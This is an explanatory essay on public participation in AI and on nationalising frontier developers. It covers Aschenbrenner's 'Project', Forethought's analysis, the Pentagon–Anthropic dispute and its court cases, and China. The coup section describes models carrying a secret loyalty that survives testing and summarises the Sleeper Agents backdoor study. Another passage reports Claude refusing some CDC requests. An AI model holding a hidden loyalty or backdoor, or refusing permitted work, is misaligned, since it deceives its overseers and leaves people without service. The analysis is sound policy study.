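In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder. Manipulation is at the bottom, informing and consulting people are in the middle, and partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that applied the ladder to research on participation in AI and found that most projects only informed or consulted people. The experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI also belong in the middle of the ladder, because participants supplied the material but the companies chose the questions, processed the answers and decided what to keep.

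The same paper describes Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers influenced how their employers introduced automation. The workers had strong unions and legal protection, so an employer who ignored them could expect trouble. OpenAI's participants probably didn't know one another's names, and they could do nothing when the company turned down their proposals.

Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that any community could realistically help train the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, and concentrate on the systems that people build on top of them. That focus makes sense for a school or a farm that wants a say in its own software. But it understates who can have power over frontier AI. People can vote on whether to release a model without being able to train one, just as most shareholders elect directors without that ability.

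Timing is another problem. A second review they cite found that most participation comes after developers have settled the core of the design. Anthropic had already decided to build and sell a chatbot when it consulted the thousand Americans. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover organisational or governance decisions, and worry that it could distract from them. Most people tell pollsters they want a slower pace, human control and protection for jobs, and rules about how a model talks to users won't give them any of these.

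A company could easily make consultation more binding by promising in advance to adopt any change that, say, two thirds of a panel supports, unless it publishes its reasons for refusing and lets the panel reply. Such a rule would still have let OpenAI refuse to allow tailored political messages, but would have made it harder for the company to drop a proposal merely because it was inconvenient.

Decisions about release are harder, since they depend on secret test results and a developer may have only weeks to make them. An assembly could not meet for every new model, but it could decide beforehand how much risk the public should bear for what kind of benefit, and leave testers to apply that standard to each model. It might, for example, accept a small increase in online fraud in return for better medical advice, but reject almost any increase in the risk of a pandemic.

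A legislature would have to enact such a standard for it to bind every developer. The legislature should also be able to change it, because nobody can vote out sixty people chosen by lot. A public fund's votes would be another way to gain power over the companies, but officials would cast them, not ordinary people. Either way, the public would depend on politicians, whom many people polled in September did not trust with AI.

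## Would government control concentrate power further?

Every binding form of public involvement gives the state some power over AI, and a few writers want to give it nearly all of that power through nationalisation. A government nationalises a private company when it takes ownership or control of it, whether by buying it, passing a law, or using defence contracts that leave the shares in private hands. Voters could then remove the person in charge of frontier AI, which they can't do with Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. But in the United States that person would be the president, who also commands the army and chooses the heads of the intelligence agencies.

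### Calls for a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some kind of project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being literally nationalised. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over.

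Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would at first be the most powerful military weapon. He doubts that any company could keep it from Chinese spies. A state can vet researchers, monitor them constantly and defend the data centres against attack.

A single project could also slow down when it needed to. A merged project three months ahead of China could spend two months investigating a worrying test result and keep its lead, but if three American companies are each a month apart, none can do that without losing its place.

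In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a government project would be more accountable than a private one. He fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He argues that the courts, elections and military traditions that restrain a government have lasted for centuries, whereas the developers' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

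By December 2026 the government had a task force and early access to some models, and had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. But the leading developers were still separate companies, so Aschenbrenner's forecast was at best half right, with a year or two remaining.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and a high priority for their supplies, which meant public money more than public ownership. Critics complained that it offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report, focused on espionage and concluded that Chinese agents had almost certainly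 penetrated every American frontier developer.

A Senate bill from September 2025 raised the possibility of nationalisation. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also draw up options for controlling it, "including potential nationalization", though the bill itself would not nationalise anything.

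The bill would require developers to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Those that refused would have to pay at least $1 million a day and keep their models off the market. The bill limits requests to what the testing programme needs, but has no rule on who else in government may use the weights.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman supports nationalisation from the left, and he isn't naive about the state, having helped report Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a handful of untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction, and that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model over the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in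 damage. He unfairly reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for one emergency power doesn't make smaller harms legal. His complaint that outsiders can't see inside the companies is much stronger, though it supports inspectors at least as strongly as it supports state ownership.

### One project or several?

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, analyzes a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper compares a single project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

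A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Some competition is also useful because rivals look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A regulator could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips should speed up development and give the project a longer lead, some of which it could use to work on safety. But more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas could slow it down, and China might respond by pooling its own chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause development at the critical moment.

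A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the state's best security. But if it were very large, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than several companies would. It would also be a more valuable target than any one company, so spies would try harder and start earlier. Forethought concludes that merging the projects would probably stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, but might not stop China.

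Events since 2024 have weakened the security argument a little. Chinese developers have published strong models of their own and have also trained models on answers collected from American ones. Securing the model weights would prevent neither. To prevent the copying, the project would have to stop selling its best models to the public, which would concentrate power even more.

Forethought is most confident about that last point. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes. It would have little commercial reason to offer good models cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Because there is only one president, the government would also be more closely entangled with a single project than with each of five.

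Rules could limit the project's power, for example by requiring it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and by forbidding it to lobby or buy media companies. But abandoning such rules would be easier than getting rid of rival developers. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain about this and says no one should be confident of the opposite.

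Supporters of a merger often reply that it will happen anyway, so the government should start early and do it well. Belfield relied partly on this argument to defend going from four projects to one. Forethought answers that rising costs lead to few developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 billion to develop and customers will spend $250 billion on such models. Two companies could split the market and each make a $25 billion profit. Forethought's argument fails if the leader's AI improves itself so fast that no rival can catch up, a possibility Forethought takes seriously. It suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model.

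### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme danger, which is that someone could use AI to seize a country. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many helpers, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary.

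- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- Someone who controls AI development could give a model a secret loyalty. The model would behave well in tests, help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. An army might then adopt one of those successors for its drones.
- A small group could keep the best models for itself. It would have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents had much weaker help.

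These mechanisms need AI that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry, which today's models can't do without people. There is already some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Hubinger's team had planted it and so knew what to look for, but an auditor checking for a real secret loyalty would not.

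The best reply to Aschenbrenner is that the state's checks on power depend on people, and he expects AI to replace those people. He trusts the checks because they have worked for centuries, and his own example is generals who refuse illegal orders. If a chief executive could stage a coup because the company no longer needed its staff, a president could do the same once the army no longer needed its soldiers.

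A president would also need fewer steps to seize power. A chief executive has no army and would have to plant a secret loyalty in systems that someone else bought and tested. A president who ran the only AI project could order loyal systems and put a friend in charge of testing them. Nationalisation would therefore reduce the danger from chief executives and increase the danger from heads of government. Whether that is an improvement depends mostly on how well the state's other institutions work at the time, which an election could change.

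### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer objects to state control because he thinks governments are bad at choosing technologies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and rejects both. He argues that markets discover what works because many firms try different ideas and most of them fail, while under state ownership officials would have to decide in advance which firms and technical methods deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

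The history of communications partly supports concerns about government control. In the 1970s the British Post Office had a monopoly on telephones, and customers could wait months for a line. But the internet grew out of a network funded by the US Defense Department, so governments can do well in the early stages of a technology.

Thierer's objection is strong against a state monopoly on AI products but weaker against a project that kept only the most dangerous models to itself, because the market, though good at discovering what customers want, is poor at discovering how to prevent a pandemic. He could reply that general regulation would deal with the pandemic. He may well be right, but writing and enforcing rules that the leading companies couldn't ignore would also make the state powerful.

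### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began in 2025 tested whether a developer and a government can restrain each other. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic let them do things its commercial customers couldn't, such as offensive hacking, but its contract terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

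In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency can already buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI could turn millions of those records into a file on each person.

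The government also had a serious case. Elected leaders decide how the country fights, within limits set by Congress and the courts, and a supplier has no mandate to add its own. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It could still reasonably object to the clause, because nobody knows in advance what a war will require, and a commander shouldn't have to ask a company's lawyers whether a missile defence system counts as autonomous.

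Officials also argued that they couldn't trust Anthropic. Nobody can fully inspect an AI model, so a developer that strongly opposed its customer's policies might change the model without the customer noticing. The government's concern was that the model could be secretly loyal to its developer. Its lawyers repeatedly cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

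On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The second option would have come close to temporarily nationalising Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

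A formal designation followed on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a law that officials rarely use, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

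### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | The government broke the law | The government acted lawfully, by two votes to one |
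| Main reason | Officials punished Anthropic for its criticism, gave it no chance to respond first, and had no good evidence that it would sabotage a model | The department had "ample support" for finding a risk, and weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job |

The San Francisco judge found the government's evidence weak. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model, which left "trust" as the government's only remaining argument. The judge found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger, and were later discussing work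 with its Mythos model. But the judge agreed that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

The appeals court deferred much more to the government. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, 2026). In September, Bot Mutiny reports, a majority of the same panel held that the department had good grounds to see a national-security risk in its staff or contractors continuing to use Claude in its systems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear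 the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November.

The rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. A government should be able to drop a supplier it distrusts, even for poor reasons, because soldiers have to rely on what it buys. Barring a contractor from using Claude to write advertisements is much harder to defend, and the San Francisco court was right to treat it as a punishment.

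Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon restrained the other very well. Anthropic could refuse to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model without the two limits. Competition between developers stops any one of them from dictating military policy, but it also lets a government look for the supplier that sets the fewest conditions. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

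The government could do far more damage. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and every other developer could see that disagreeing with the government risked similar losses. The courts provided some protection, but slowly. The San Francisco ruling came six days before the department's deadline for removing Claude.

If the government had owned Anthropic, there would have been no negotiation or lawsuit. An internal memo would have removed Claude's two limits, and the public might never have heard about them.

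### Private developers in China

China has several competing AI developers, most of them private, and the state has considerable power over all of them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The rules require the output of these services to reflect "core socialist values". Many firms have Communist Party committees, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to help the intelligence services. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake and a board seat in a key subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops AI models and runs TikTok's Chinese sister app.

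The state can also make an example of a company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the listing of his payments company, Ant, which would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Ma largely disappeared from public life for years.

The Chinese case uncomfortably resembles Anthropic's, because both governments hurt a company soon after its leader had criticised official policy. Unlike in China, however, Amodei went on giving interviews, and Anthropic sued the government and won one of its two cases. China's experience is good evidence that having several developers does little to spread power if none of them can safely refuse the state, so a country needs independent courts as well as competing developers.

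### Making state power safer

A government that wants a larger role in AI could have one agency test models, another buy them for the military, and a third investigate abuses. This would prevent some mistakes, since the agency buying the models would not also be testing them. It would do little to stop a determined US president from controlling all three, because the president appoints their heads and has already dismissed members of a supposedly independent commission. American states are a better check on the president, who can't dismiss their officials. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware changed OpenAI's restructuring without seeking federal approval.

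Courts are also independent, but they usually act after the damage is done. They defer to the government on security, and people can't challenge a secret programme they don't know about. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs, including journalists and human rights groups, couldn't prove that anyone had spied on them. Congress could let security-cleared judges review the use of AI for surveillance beforehand. America's court for foreign intelligence warrants does something similar, but it approves nearly everything and often hears only the government's side. A new court would need a permanent lawyer to argue against the government.

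Only Congress can settle the question behind the Pentagon dispute. "Any lawful use" is a reasonable contract term if the law is up to date. If Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, the remedy is a new law that binds the Pentagon whichever company it buys from. Such a law would protect Americans much better than Anthropic's terms of service did, and no official could accuse a supplier of making military policy.

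Congress would also have to supervise any national project. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress and even the vice president, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. Confirmation happens only once, so annual budgets and an authorisation that expires would give Congress more lasting control. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is sensible, but seven years is a very long time in AI, so a two-year limit would fit better.

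Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want published rules for how governments use advanced AI, and outside audits for secret loyalties. The systems could also be built to refuse plainly illegal orders, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, just as the soldiers they replace have a duty to do. This is compatible with "any lawful use", since such orders aren't lawful. But a system would sometimes misjudge the law, and whoever trains it could quietly remove the refusal. Auditors from Congress, the courts and at least one rival developer should therefore all be able to test it.

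One proposed safeguard is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company's model controlled every military drone, a secret loyalty built into that model could give a plotter control of the whole fleet. With three suppliers, the plotter would have to corrupt three companies, and each company's models could help check the others'. But the government would have to secure three developers instead of one, which would cost more and give spies more targets.

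Forethought describes two compromises between a free market and a single project. In one, a central project does only the pre-training and safety testing, then shares models close to the frontier with private companies, which adapt and sell them. In the other, several companies build their own models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. Both would let the state stop a dangerous training run. The second is safer if the state misuses its power, because the companies would keep their own chips, researchers and lawyers. Capturing the approving body would let a president approve or block training runs but, unlike capturing the central project, would not give them the country's best model.
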